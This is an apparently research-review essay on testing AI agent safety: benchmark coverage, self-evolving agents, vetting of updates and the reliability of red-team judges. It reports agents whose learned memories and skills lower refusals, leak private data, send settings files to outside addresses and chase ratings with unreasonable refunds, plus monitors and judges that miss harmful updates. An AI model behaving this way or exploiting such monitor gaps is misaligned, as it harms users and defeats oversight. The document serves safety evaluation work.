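In the first stage, a language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists chains of calls that a real user might set off. For each chain, it names a step that could go wrong. The agent might choose between two search results without asking, act on outdated information, or fail to check that an action worked. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the quarter's financial results to "the billing head". The agent finds the email and searches the contacts, which list two billing heads, one of them an outside contractor. It sends the results to whichever comes first, so the search looks like a precaution but doesn't stop them from going to the wrong person.

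In the second stage, the model turns each of these patterns into specific requests, with names, files and contacts. It varies the user's job, so a payment problem might involve a start-up's finance chief running the payroll or a charity's treasurer paying out grants. It also varies how much the user leaves to the agent, and some users have told the agent to go ahead without asking.

Chen and colleagues start with patterns because there are far fewer patterns than possible scenarios. A model that writes scenarios directly tends to repeat the obvious ones.

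The researchers say they don't assume that the user is malicious. But they wrote the second-stage prompt to produce requests that imply someone has already checked the details, which pressures the agent to skip its own check. They also specified that any deception should imitate a manager or a trusted supplier. The scenarios are therefore harder than a typical day's requests.

### Rule resistance

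Two failures can look different and have the same cause, so counting failures is a poor way to find out what an older test missed. Chen and colleagues count a failure as new if preventing it would take a safety rule that the older test doesn't supply. They call this property rule resistance and measure it in four steps:

1. For each case in an existing benchmark (a published set of tests), a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the failure. Each rule begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
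2. A program selects the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, then the rule that fixes the most of those left, and so on. The researchers remove rules that repeat each other. In the main experiment, this left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
3. The agent attempts the new scenarios with the first rule in its instructions. Those it now handles safely drop out, and the rest go on to the next rule.
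4. The share of scenarios that are still unsafe after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

Suppose a firm's payment agent has one tool that searches a list of payees and another that transfers money. An old benchmark contains two failures. In one, the agent paid more than the invoice amount. In the other, it paid into a bank account whose details had recently changed. The resulting rules are that the agent must not pay more than the invoice amount and must ask the user before paying into an account whose details have changed.

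SafeAudit then writes ten new scenarios. The first rule makes four of them safe and the second makes three safe, which leaves three, an uncovered rate of 30%. In one of the three, the user asks the agent to pay Lakeside's invoice of £400. The list contains Lakeside Catering and Lakeside Cleaning, and the firm has paid both before. The agent pays £400 to the caterer, but the invoice came from the cleaner.

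Neither rule prevents this, because the amount is correct and the account hasn't changed. The agent would need a third rule to ask the user whenever a search returns more than one payee. Yet the old benchmark used both tools, so its tool coverage was 100%.

### Results on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested three benchmarks, using four environments from each. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful uses of tools, and ToolSafety covers failures with outside services. They compared SafeAudit with two other ways of writing scenarios. One, an adapted version of SIRAJ, starts from a fixed list of risks. The other, DirectGen, asks a language model for ways the agent could fail. Each method was limited to 500 scenarios per environment, and SafeAudit wrote 20 for each of 25 patterns.

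Three models took turns running the agent. The table averages the published uncovered rates over the three models and the four environments of each benchmark:

| Benchmark that supplied the rules | SafeAudit | SIRAJ | DirectGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 46.3% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| ToolSafety | 34.9% | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| AgentHarm | 13.2% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The paper's main finding is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. SafeAudit's rate averaged 31% across all three benchmarks, but it exceeded 20% in only 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, and in none of the 12 that used AgentHarm. SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations, and SIRAJ had the highest in the other five.

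These rates come from three small 2024 models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, so they don't describe current agents. The researchers also tested five stronger models on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, but these models date from 2025 and aren't current either. GPT-5's uncovered rates were between 6.6% and 13.4%, while those of Qwen3-32B, an open model, were between 27.8% and 46.4%.

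### What the uncovered rate measures

In the four environments that both experiments used, the average uncovered rate was 60% with GPT-4o mini and just under 10% with GPT-5. Both experiments used Agent-SafetyBench, so the uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is safer to begin with and better at applying a rule to a case that the rule doesn't quite describe.

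A weak agent can also make a benchmark look more complete, because an agent that can't work out how to transfer money won't send it to the wrong person. Llama 3.1 8B was the least capable of the three small models, but its average uncovered rate on Agent-SafetyBench was only 20%. Even without the extra rules, it completed 56% to 72% of harmless tasks in these environments. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as "security by incompetence" in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*.

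Some of the failures that SafeAudit counts as uncovered are of a kind that the benchmark already tests. Chen and colleagues sorted the remaining unsafe scenarios by how the error arose, at which stage, and which detail separated the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the scenarios were of a kind that the benchmark didn't contain. For ToolSafety, the share was between about 40% and 55%, so roughly half of the failures that its rules didn't prevent were of a kind it already tested. In those cases, the rule may have been too narrow, or the agent may have ignored it.

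The result also depends on which method generates the scenarios. Agent-SafetyBench misses 17% when measured against DirectGen's scenarios and 46% when measured against SafeAudit's. Part of SafeAudit's lead probably comes from instructing the model to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block, an instruction that DirectGen's published prompt lacks. Using a different judge lowered SafeAudit's rate for the email environment from 56.4% to 45.8%, though it remained higher than DirectGen's.

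Repeated testing lowers the rate of uncovered scenarios. A scenario counts as uncovered only if the agent fails under every rule in turn, and the email environment had 12 rules. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake nine times out of ten, whichever rule is applied. The chance that it fails all 12 times is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so SafeAudit would usually not count the scenario as uncovered, even though it is still very dangerous. With 20 rules, the chance would be only 12%. A longer list of rules can therefore make a benchmark look more complete even if the extra rules do nothing.

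Chen and colleagues also measured how the uncovered rate changes as SafeAudit writes more scenarios. In two environments, they raised the number of scenarios from 10 to 100, and the rate climbed at first and then levelled off. The rate is a share of the scenarios, not a count of different failures, so its levelling off doesn't show that SafeAudit had found nearly everything. The rate would also level off for a generator that wrote only variations on the two Lakesides.

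Software testers have a better way to estimate what a test has missed. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. If 25 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 500 randomly generated scenarios, the chance that the next scenario reveals a new kind is about 25 in 500, or 5%. SafeAudit could apply this method to its own categories of failure, but the estimate covers only failures that the scenario generator can produce.

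Chen and colleagues regard the space of unsafe interactions as unbounded, so they offer the uncovered rate as a relative measure of completeness rather than an absolute one. This is reasonable, and the rate is useful for comparing two sets of tests with the same agent, judge and scenarios. But an uncovered rate of 20% doesn't mean that a benchmark covers 80% of possible harms.

### Checking tests against published risks

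*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) presents VERA, a system that checks completeness differently, by comparing its tests with a list of known risks. A language model compiled lists of 124 kinds of risk, 77 attack methods and 30 environments from about 800 research papers. VERA builds a test by combining one item from each list, such as leaked passwords, hidden instructions and a code-hosting service.

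The lists allow 286,440 combinations. VERA tried ten environments for each pairing of a risk with an attack. It removed impossible and repeated combinations, which left 39,078 candidates, and kept 1,600 working tests, about 4% of the candidates. That share is low, but unlike SafeAudit's uncovered rate, it has a known total, so a developer can see exactly which combinations have no test.

VERA also relies less on a model's judgment of what happened. For each test, it generates a program that looks for the harm in the simulated inbox, files or accounts. But the program runs only if the attacking model reports success. Otherwise, VERA records no harm, so it can miss damage that the model failed to detect.

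The bigger limitation is that the lists contain only published risks. VERA adds a new category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, so a danger introduced by a tool released last week would be missing. VERA also checks for harm only when someone is attacking the agent, while with an ordinary user it checks whether the agent completed the task. If the agent paid the wrong Lakeside, VERA could record a failed task but not a harm.

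*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including many for models that only produce text. Of these, 170 tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, and just two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 stated explicitly which risks they left out.

### Passing the same tests as the agent changes

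A good result on one benchmark is poor evidence of safety on another. When Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks, the safety rankings agreed no better than chance. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden instructions. GPT-5.4 did very well on AgentHarm, but every attack in the AgentDojo sample succeeded against it. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different risks, but a developer who ran only one of these two would have had no warning of the other result.

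A fixed set of safety tests can also cover less of a single agent's behavior as the agent gains tools. Suppose the office assistant passes all 200 of its safety tests in March, and each test uses a different chain of three tool calls. With 12 tools there are 1,728 possible three-call chains, so the tests cover 11.6% of them. By June the assistant has 15 tools and 3,375 possible chains. It still passes all 200 tests, but they now cover only 5.9% of the chains.

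New dangers can also appear when the tools stay the same. Suppose the firm hires a second Priya Shah. The assistant's tools, permissions and model haven't changed, so comparing their hashes wouldn't trigger a new test. The old tests include only one Priya Shah, and the assistant passes them all. But when a manager asks it to send Priya her performance review, it sends the review to the wrong Priya.

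Developers could use rule resistance to detect when their tests have fallen behind. They would keep the rules from the March tests, have SafeAudit write new scenarios for the June tools, and count how many remain unsafe under those rules. To separate a change in the assistant from a change in the scenarios, they would also run the June scenarios that don't need the new tools on the March version. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and they kept the tools in each environment fixed. SafeAudit can prepare its prompts automatically from an agent's code and tool definitions, so developers wouldn't have to rewrite them by hand after every change.

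The main cost would be running the agent. In the email environment, SafeAudit generated 500 scenarios, and 282 of them were still unsafe after all 12 rules when the agent used GPT-4o mini. Those 282 alone required 3,384 runs, and the total must have been between about 3,600 and 6,000. A developer could save money by generating scenarios only for the new tools, but that would miss the second Priya Shah, who will appear in the test only if someone updates its contact list when the real one changes.

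## Agents that rewrite their own memory and instructions

When a firm hires a second Priya Shah, the assistant's surroundings change but the assistant does not. Some agents also change themselves by saving what they learn from one task and using it in the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving when its own actions, or the feedback on them, update something it will reuse.

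Typically, the language model reads the record of a finished task and the user's reaction, then writes down a lesson. The lesson may be a memory ("this client prefers mornings"), a small program that the agent keeps as a tool, or a new line in the instructions that it reads before every task. The agent changes even though no developer releases anything and the model stays the same. Hashing the files that hold these lessons would reveal every change, but they could change after almost every task, which is far too often to run a full red-team campaign each time. If each employee's assistant keeps its own memory, a firm with 200 employees soon has 200 different assistants.

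A useful lesson can become harmful when the agent applies it somewhere else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data. The tool looked for a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

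### The first evidence of misevolution

Shao and colleagues introduced the word "misevolution" for changes an agent makes to itself that lead to unintended and sometimes harmful results. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps by which it produces an answer).

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent drew up strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. After the tasks, the agent neither refused nor fulfilled a quarter of the requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. Telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

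To test tools, the researchers gave 25 pairs of similar tasks to agents based on eight models. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then receive an archive in the second that could contain a malicious file path. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This doesn't show how much of the danger came from saving the tool, because an agent that wrote a new one each time could have made the same mistake.

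The researchers also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it with ten queries after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed, so a test at round 50 would not have warned a developer. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. A single simulated history can't show how common such collapses are.

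### Harmless experience and harmful experience

An agent can become less safe without meeting a harmful task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than they had before gathering experience. In one experiment, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. It was 38% when the researchers replaced the saved experience with an equally long block of extra instructions, so the content of the memories mattered, not the length of the prompt.

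Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to carry on, but not when to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. When the researchers tested household simulations every 20 steps, the harm rate rose early and no model's rate returned to its starting level.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. The agents caused harm in 13.1% of later tasks when earlier tasks included malicious ones, but in only 1.5% when all the earlier tasks were harmless. This is compatible with the result from Zhao's team, despite the apparent disagreement, because Zhao's team finished with harmful requests and Mao's with harmless ones. Harmless experience seems to make agents more likely to do harm when asked, but in Mao's tests it seldom led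 them to cause harm on ordinary tasks.

Malicious experience had a more lasting effect. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user tells a coding agent to send local settings files to an outside address and save this as the team's standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends the files again. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session.

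An automated red-teaming agent found the patterns behind these tests. It had a target agent carry out a malicious task and save a skill from it, then ran a related harmless task with and without that skill. It kept a pattern only if the harmless task was safe without the skill and the skill was either unsafe itself or made the harmless task harmful. LLM-powered red teaming can therefore find harms that depend on what an agent has learned, if the test includes the learning.

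Users can also teach an agent bad habits by praising shortcuts. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that mixed sound and misleading entries, then ran three rounds of related tasks. In the tests with office-style tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe responses rose from 75.9% to 84.3% across the rounds. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, they rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. With safety instructions added to the prompt, the final figure was still 89.1%.

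### Personal assistants and their twins

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures how learning affects a personal assistant by comparing each assistant with an otherwise identical one that cannot learn. Both work in a simulated workspace of 89 linked files about a fictional user, including emails, medical appointments and bank records. Each of the 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks followed by five safety tests. The learning assistant may rewrite its instructions, memory or tools only during the ordinary tasks. The study ran the assistants on three models in turn, for a total of 720 safety tests.

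The assistants that learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests. The twins failed none, but this is because of how the tests were made. A language model revised each test up to five times to find a version that the learning assistant failed and its twin passed. The results therefore show that such failures occur, but don't measure how common they are.

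A fairer count includes every version the search tried. The learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the learning assistant failed, and in 242 only the twin did. This count still favours the twins somewhat, because the search kept moving towards tests that the twins would pass.

In one sequence, an assistant wrote itself a permanent rule to include full member and group numbers in all insurance and benefits paperwork, which is useful on a claim form. When the user later asked it to tell a friend that they might be late for dinner, its reply included the insurance numbers, a bank account number and the account balance. The example is a little contrived because the test request asked for the ID numbers and banking details, but the twin received the same request and responded safely.

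Assistants that could write their own tools were the most dangerous, failing 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that could edit their instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. One tool removed sensitive details only if the assistant requested it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks an assistant's reasoning before the assistant answers. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools, where the reasoning can look harmless because the fault is inside the tool.

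Comparison with the twin shows that learning as a whole contributed to a failure, but not which lesson was responsible. Identifying the lesson would require comparing two assistants that differ only in that lesson. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to stored memories, comparing pairs of runs to estimate how a memory changes the agent's next action and what follows from that action.

### Testing an update before keeping it

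A developer can prevent some of these failures by treating each lesson as a proposal. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping proposed updates separate from the running system until someone has assessed them, and having something the agent cannot modify decide whether to accept them.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), from Kicker, which makes a personal health assistant, tests a procedure for deciding whether to adopt changes to an agent's instructions. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, although here the researchers wrote the proposed changes themselves. The procedure runs the new and current instructions on the same cases, reruns any cases that fail, and temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the cause. It allows two attempts at a repair, and adopts the new version only if that version is no riskier than the current one and passes a test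 of usefulness.

In one case, the owner asks the assistant to deal with the inbox. One email contains a blood-pressure reading and a change of medication, and another claims a benefits company needs these details. With the proposed instructions, the assistant drafted a message disclosing the details in two of three runs. With the repaired instructions, it summarised the emails and asked the owner before forwarding anything.

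The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt an update, 12 on grounds of risk and 8 on grounds of usefulness. But all 21 attempts came from two edits that the researchers had designed to be risky, so a procedure that rejected everything would have scored 21 out of 21. In a separate experiment, a repair reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none. Those runs covered only 28 attacks, each run three times, and a handwritten rule about what the owner had authorised did equally well.

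Kicker also found that deleting a memory may not remove it permanently. The researchers deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone. After 11 idle minutes, an entry reappeared because the assistant still had the material it had extracted the first one from.

### DoppelVet and updates that look the same

Testing an update before adoption works only if the checker can tell a safe update from a harmful one. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the checker often can't. In one example, a small grid puzzle, an agent must reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program reach the goal in five steps and earn a task score of 50, but two of them knock the sushi off course.

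The agent's built-in checker receives only the task score and the number of steps, which are the same for all four programs, so it must give all four the same verdict, whatever its pass mark. The office assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it can save one of two lessons about arranging meetings, either to look at when colleagues are busy or to open their appointments to see which could move. Both lessons get the meeting booked in five steps, but the second also exposes a colleague's clinic visit.

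DoppelVet looks for this kind of hidden difference in three stages:

1. It generates alternatives to the proposed update and keeps those that give the built-in checker exactly the same readings. From these it picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposal's. If there is none, it leaves the agent unchanged.
2. It runs the proposal and the alternative from the same saved state, then asks a language model whether the proposal is less safe. It asks twice, with the two records in opposite orders, and averages the scores, because such judges can be swayed by which record comes first.
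3. It accepts the proposal, rejects it or abstains. Fixed checks must also pass, and it stores the earlier state so that the developer can restore it.

Duan and colleagues tried this with nine language models as judges. They measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the grid puzzles, the judges' average rose from 0.762 when they saw each update alone to 0.940 with DoppelVet. For memories used in customer-service conversations, it rose from 0.681 to 0.826. The strongest judges gained almost nothing in the puzzles, where Claude Opus 5 went from 0.994 to 0.996. In the customer-service test, the researchers compared each memory with a run they knew to be free of violations. A developer with a new update wouldn't have such a run.

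In the longest experiment, the researchers started with 464 puzzle programs and put each through ten generations of updates. Every accepted update became the starting point for the next. They switched off monitoring and restoration, so the results depend only on which updates each method accepted. Converted from percentages into numbers of programs, the results are:

| Method of choosing updates | Accepted a harmful update | Fell below starting level at least once | Ended below starting level |
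|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 220 | 141 | 36 |
| One judge, each update alone | 90 | 50 | 22 |
| Four critics, each update alone | 59 | 31 | 18 |
| DoppelVet | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The headline fall in degradation, from 30.39% to 0.43%, comes from the third column. A program counts as degraded if at least one accepted version scores below the original on a hidden measure of performance, even if a later version recovers. With the built-in checker, 105 of the 141 degraded programs had recovered by the end. A program that improves and then gets worse doesn't count as degraded unless it drops below its original level, which helps explain why many more programs accepted a harmful update than became degraded.

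Duan and colleagues also report that DoppelVet accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it had the chance to accept, so its results did not come from blocking everything. But the experiment used only puzzle programs, whose side effects the designers had defined in advance. The gain was much smaller when a customer-service agent used the chosen memories in 176 new conversations. The agent broke rules in 34 of them with DoppelVet and in 40 with the original checker.

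DoppelVet also judges only which of two updates is safer, so it may accept a harmful one if the alternative is equally bad. And showing the judge a more discreet way to book the meeting may not help if it doesn't classify opening a colleague's appointments as harmful.

### When a detected failure stays in use

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs to use less compute or to be clearer. One version that uses less compute saves the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the user's access token changes. This is safe until the service lets people pass their permissions on to others. Someone can then withdraw a permission further up the chain without changing the token, and the agent keeps acting as if it still had access.

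The researchers introduced changes of this kind partway through 48 development histories, each with an archive of earlier programs. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it had earned a high score before the change. Those 22 archives all contained a correct program as well. When the researchers rescored the archives under the new conditions, all 48 histories produced programs that were safe on the original tests, but three failed on new combinations of events.

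A failure can also persist when the scores are up to date. If the current program and every proposed replacement fail, a rule that keeps the current version leaves a faulty program running. This happened 14 times in a matched test with two language models as editors. Keeping the current version never restored safety, while going back to the original program did so every time. Going back was reliable only because the researchers had started from correct programs. A developer whose first version may be flawed needs the more cautious rule that Zhang and colleagues also tested, which is to go back to an earlier version that passes the current tests and to pause the agent if there isn't one.

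Kicker's procedure keeps the current instructions whenever no new version passes. DoppelVet likewise leaves the agent unchanged when it rejects an update or abstains, although its monitoring can restore an earlier state after a later violation. Both rules are sensible if the current version is safe, but they can also preserve harmful behavior the agent has already learned. For example, if the office assistant has learned to open colleagues' appointments, rejecting its next lesson leaves that habit in place.

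### From testing updates to tracking an agent

These methods come closer to tracking harms than searching for attacks does, because they run the same tests on an agent before and after a change. A twin that can't learn is especially useful. If a developer switches to a stricter judge in June, that judge scores both the agent and its twin, so the gap between them still reflects what the agent has learned.

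Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. Suppose each accepted lesson raises the office assistant's leak rate by half a percentage point, too little for a small test to detect. After 20 lessons the rate is ten percentage points higher, but no single comparison has detected the increase. The developer would need to keep a copy of the original assistant and compare every later version with that as well.

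The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. In *Small but Mighty* (2026), the existing tests for a coding agent rejected only 25.3% of edits that changed its behaviour, while an automatically generated set rejected 59.9%. The generated tests also rejected 4.0% of the edits that changed nothing. The changes in behaviour were not necessarily harmful, but a test that misses a change can't be used to assess its consequences. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 new rules for itself and the system rejected 46% of them. Most of the rejected rules solved the immediate problem but damaged behaviour that the tests protected, and the tests would not have detected damage to any other behaviour.

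Automated red teaming could help by writing new tests for each lesson, much as Mao's red-teaming agent did when it looked for dangerous skills. But all of these experiments used simulated or purpose-built environments and harms that the researchers had defined. Chen and colleagues also found few studies that tested a repaired agent after it had resumed learning. They point out that one successful path proves an attack works, whereas a repair has to hold everywhere the agent might reuse the bad lesson, including in later lessons derived from it.

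The feedback the office assistant receives makes this harder. The manager who learned about a colleague's weekly clinic visits may well praise the answer. An assistant that learns from praise would save the method it used and give other managers the same kind of answer. A usefulness test would favour keeping that lesson, and the colleague has no way to give the assistant feedback.

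## Comparing red-team scores from two dates

Suppose the office assistant's harmful path rate (HPR) was 8% in March and is 14% in June. The developer wants to know whether the assistant has become more dangerous. But the score also depends on the attacker that writes the scenarios, the judge that reads the records and the environment in which the tests run. To isolate the assistant, the developer has to keep the other three the same for both versions:

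| What may have changed | Example | How to isolate the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An administrator widens its reading permission | Record the full configuration, since this is the change to measure |
| Attacker | A newer model writes the scenarios | Replay the same scenarios, or run the same search on both versions |
| Judge | A stricter model reads the records | Have one judge score the saved records from both dates |
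| Test environment | The simulated contact list gains a second Priya Shah | Start both versions from the same files, accounts and simulated tools |

Even then, the score will vary by chance.

Keeping the same model names doesn't guarantee that the models are the same. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their agents and the names of the hosted models those agents used, but they warn that the software, load and routing behind a hosted model can still change at any time. Such changes could affect the attacker, the judge and the simulated tools as well as the agent. The developer can guard against much of this by retesting the March version in June, alongside the new one.

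### When the attacker changes

An automated attacker has to work out why its last attack failed and then write a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) gave these jobs either to the agent under attack or to separate sessions of the same model. Programs checked the resulting accounts and files to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

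The attacks succeeded on 57.3% of the tasks when separate sessions diagnosed the agent's failures and wrote the next attack. The success rate rose to 63.2% when the agent diagnosed its own failures and a separate session wrote the next attack. It fell to 46.2% when the agent did both, partly because the agent often refused to help attack itself. The agents under attack were the same throughout, so changing the attacker's design alone moved the score by 17 percentage points.

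The agent is a good critic because it still has the instructions, tool results and reasoning behind its decision. Removing the reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 6 to 17 points. Because the agent serves as the critic, part of the attacker changes whenever the agent does, so the method is good for finding harms but hard to use for tracking them. If the June version of the office assistant no longer exposes its reasoning, attacks on it may become weaker and its score may fall, even though the assistant is no safer.

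The number of attempts also affects the score. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that scored one attack method on a single final attempt and another on the best of 392 attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

Running each task more times can also raise the reported rate of harm. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 fixed tasks, running each task four times. With Claude Opus 4.8, 19.1% of runs caused harm, but 25.4% of tasks led to harm in at least one run. A developer who switched from the first measure to the second would report an increase of about six percentage points for the same agent.

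### How much depends on the judge

X-AgentRed normally counts a harm only if both judges confirm it, but Jung and colleagues also calculated its HPR under other rules:

| Model running the agent | Both judges | Either judge | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Claude Opus 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% | 23.6% | 46.0% |
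| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% | 39.6% | 52.8% |

Counting a scenario as harmful if either judge found harm, rather than only if both did, raised the HPR by 15.2 to 30.4 percentage points. With the Claude agent, at least one judge found harm in 71 of the 250 scenarios, and both found harm in 19.

The choice of judge can also change how dangerous an update looks. If a developer moves the agent from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the HPR nearly triples with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, from 16.4% to 46.0%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it rises only from 19.6% to 23.6%. Each judge may be more lenient towards its own company's model. Four agents are too few to establish this, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges can favour their own model's output.

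Using the same judge on both dates doesn't remove the problem if the judge makes different mistakes with each version. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected score as:

reported rate = (share of real harms the judge catches × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the office assistant causes harm in 5% of scenarios in both March and June, and the judge catches 80% of those harms. In March the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, so the reported rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 5.9%. The June version writes longer replies that mention more colleagues, and the false alarm rate rises to 6%. The reported rate is then 9.7%, although the assistant is no more harmful.

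*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two automated evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The study applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A human annotator found harm in 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses, a difference that chance could easily explain. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark flagged 4.4% of the Llama 2 responses and 1.9% of the Llama 3 responses, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%.

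The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. If the two models had been successive versions of one product, the product would have appeared to be getting safer under the HarmBench classifier and more dangerous under OpenAI's tool.

The cutoff for harm also affects the measured rate. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Many studies don't explain such choices. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

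Large differences in attack success depended less on the choice of evaluator. Under all eight evaluators, an attack that suppresses a model's refusals had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than one that adds odd text to the prompt. The study used older models that only produced text, and one person labelled the responses, so its exact error rates may not apply to agents.

The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. A developer could therefore use several judges and have a person review the cases they disagree on. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels, found some kinds of request on which the judges almost always agreed and were consistently wrong. On average, the judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only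 responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases and not to all responses.

A change of judge is the easiest of the four changes to correct for. If the developer has saved the March records, the June judge can score both sets. When the judge marks only a few dozen records as harmful, a person can also check them all. Jung and colleagues read all 192 records their judges had marked as harmful, looking for signs that the search had learned to exploit the judges, and found none. But they didn't measure the judges' accuracy, so their results don't show which judging rule is most accurate.

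Another option is to replace the judge with a program. Feng and colleagues wrote programs that check, for example, whether a password has reached an outside server. Such programs give consistent verdicts, but only for harms that somebody has defined precisely in advance.

### Chance and a learning attacker

X-AgentRed ran in five batches of 50 scenarios, with the same tools and judges. Jung and colleagues report HPRs of 20%, 44%, 30%, 36% and 28% for the GLM-5.2 agent. A developer who ran the first batch in March and the second in June would conclude that the risk had more than doubled, although the agent had not changed.

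The attacker had changed, because every batch after the first used lessons from earlier runs. But chance could explain much of the variation between batches. Across all five, 79 of the 250 scenarios (31.6%) caused harm. If that were the true rate for every batch, about 95% of batches of 50 would have an HPR between 19% and 44%, as all five did. Under the same assumption, chance alone would make five batches differ at least this much about 11% of the time.

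The scores also don't show the steady increase one might expect from a learning attacker. The average across the four agents was 16.5% in the first batch, 24% in the second, and 16%, 19% and 20.5% in the next three. Jung and colleagues ran the five batches only once for each agent, so their results can't separate the effect of learning from chance.

Repeating a whole campaign gives better evidence. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents with an attacker that learns from earlier attempts. It ran the same campaign three times on one agent, with 900 attempts each time, and the success rates were 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. Only the random choices made while writing and selecting attacks were meant to differ between runs.

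An ordinary test comparing the highest and lowest results gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a change, but here the agent had not changed. Picking the two most extreme of three results exaggerates the difference. The test also assumes that attempts are independent, but when an attacker learns, an early success can shape many later attempts.

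The same uncertainty affects Huang and colleagues' comparison of the full attacker with weaker versions of it. They report that the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.0% when they removed the component that uses a language model to rewrite attacks. But two of the three runs with the full attacker scored 12.1% and 11.0%, so the fall could be due to chance.

### An illustration with 250 scenarios

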